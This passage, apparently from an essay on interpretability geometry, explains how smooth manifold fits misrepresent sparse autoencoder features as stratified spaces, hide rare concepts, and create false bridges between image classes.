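Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds three features, each with its own direction and a strength that is often zero and never negative. Inputs with none of them active give a single point, those with one active lie on a ray, and those with two active lie on a quarter of a plane. Inputs with all three active fill a three-dimensional region. Together, these sets form one corner of a solid cube, which is a stratified space.

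A smooth fit would have three dimensions everywhere, even for inputs that use only one feature. It would also extend the surface past zero to negative strengths, which no input produces. If each feature were simply present or absent, the activations would be eight separate points, but the fit would still include a continuous range of partly present features. These errors follow from the geometry, and none of the experiments above tests for them directly.

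### Rare concepts

A feature that adds a vector of length 1 to one activation in 10,000 contributes only about 0.0001 to the variance. Leaving it out barely increases the error of a fitted surface, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the concept is absent or that its few examples are noise.

Dimension estimates can also hide rare concepts. If two examples lie close together and far from everything else, each one's second-nearest neighbour is many times further away than its nearest. TwoNN uses the ratio of these two distances and normally discards the largest 10% of ratios, which removes such pairs. Robinson, Dey and Sweet found tokens whose surroundings have an estimated dimension of zero, meaning the tokens are isolated at the scale of the measurement.

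More data would help, but it can take a lot. If a concept varies around a circle and occurs in one text in 10,000, collecting the 175 random points given by the formula of Niyogi and colleagues would take about 1.75 million texts. Searching for texts about that concept would take much less work, but the researcher would have to know what to look for.

### Jumps between categories

Image data may form several separate manifolds. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) argues that assuming a single manifold is too restrictive, because it requires every kind of image to vary in the same number of ways. Schulte and Rügamer summarise the evidence that images of the same class seem to form a connected region, while different classes seem to lie in separate regions with different estimated dimensions. Classes with a higher dimension were harder for networks to recognise,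 and giving those classes more weight in training improved accuracy.

A smooth fit would fill the gaps between these regions with images that do not exist and give all the regions the same dimension. On the weekday circle in Llama, it would show a continuous path from Monday to Tuesday. However, some spaces between clusters are not empty, as the uncertain predictions in Mabrok's pictures illustrate.

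Fitting a separate surface to each category avoids false bridges between categories, but the analyst must first know what the categories are. Without labels, the analyst has to infer them from gaps in the data, and a gap is visible only if neighbouring points on each side of it are much closer together than the gap is wide.
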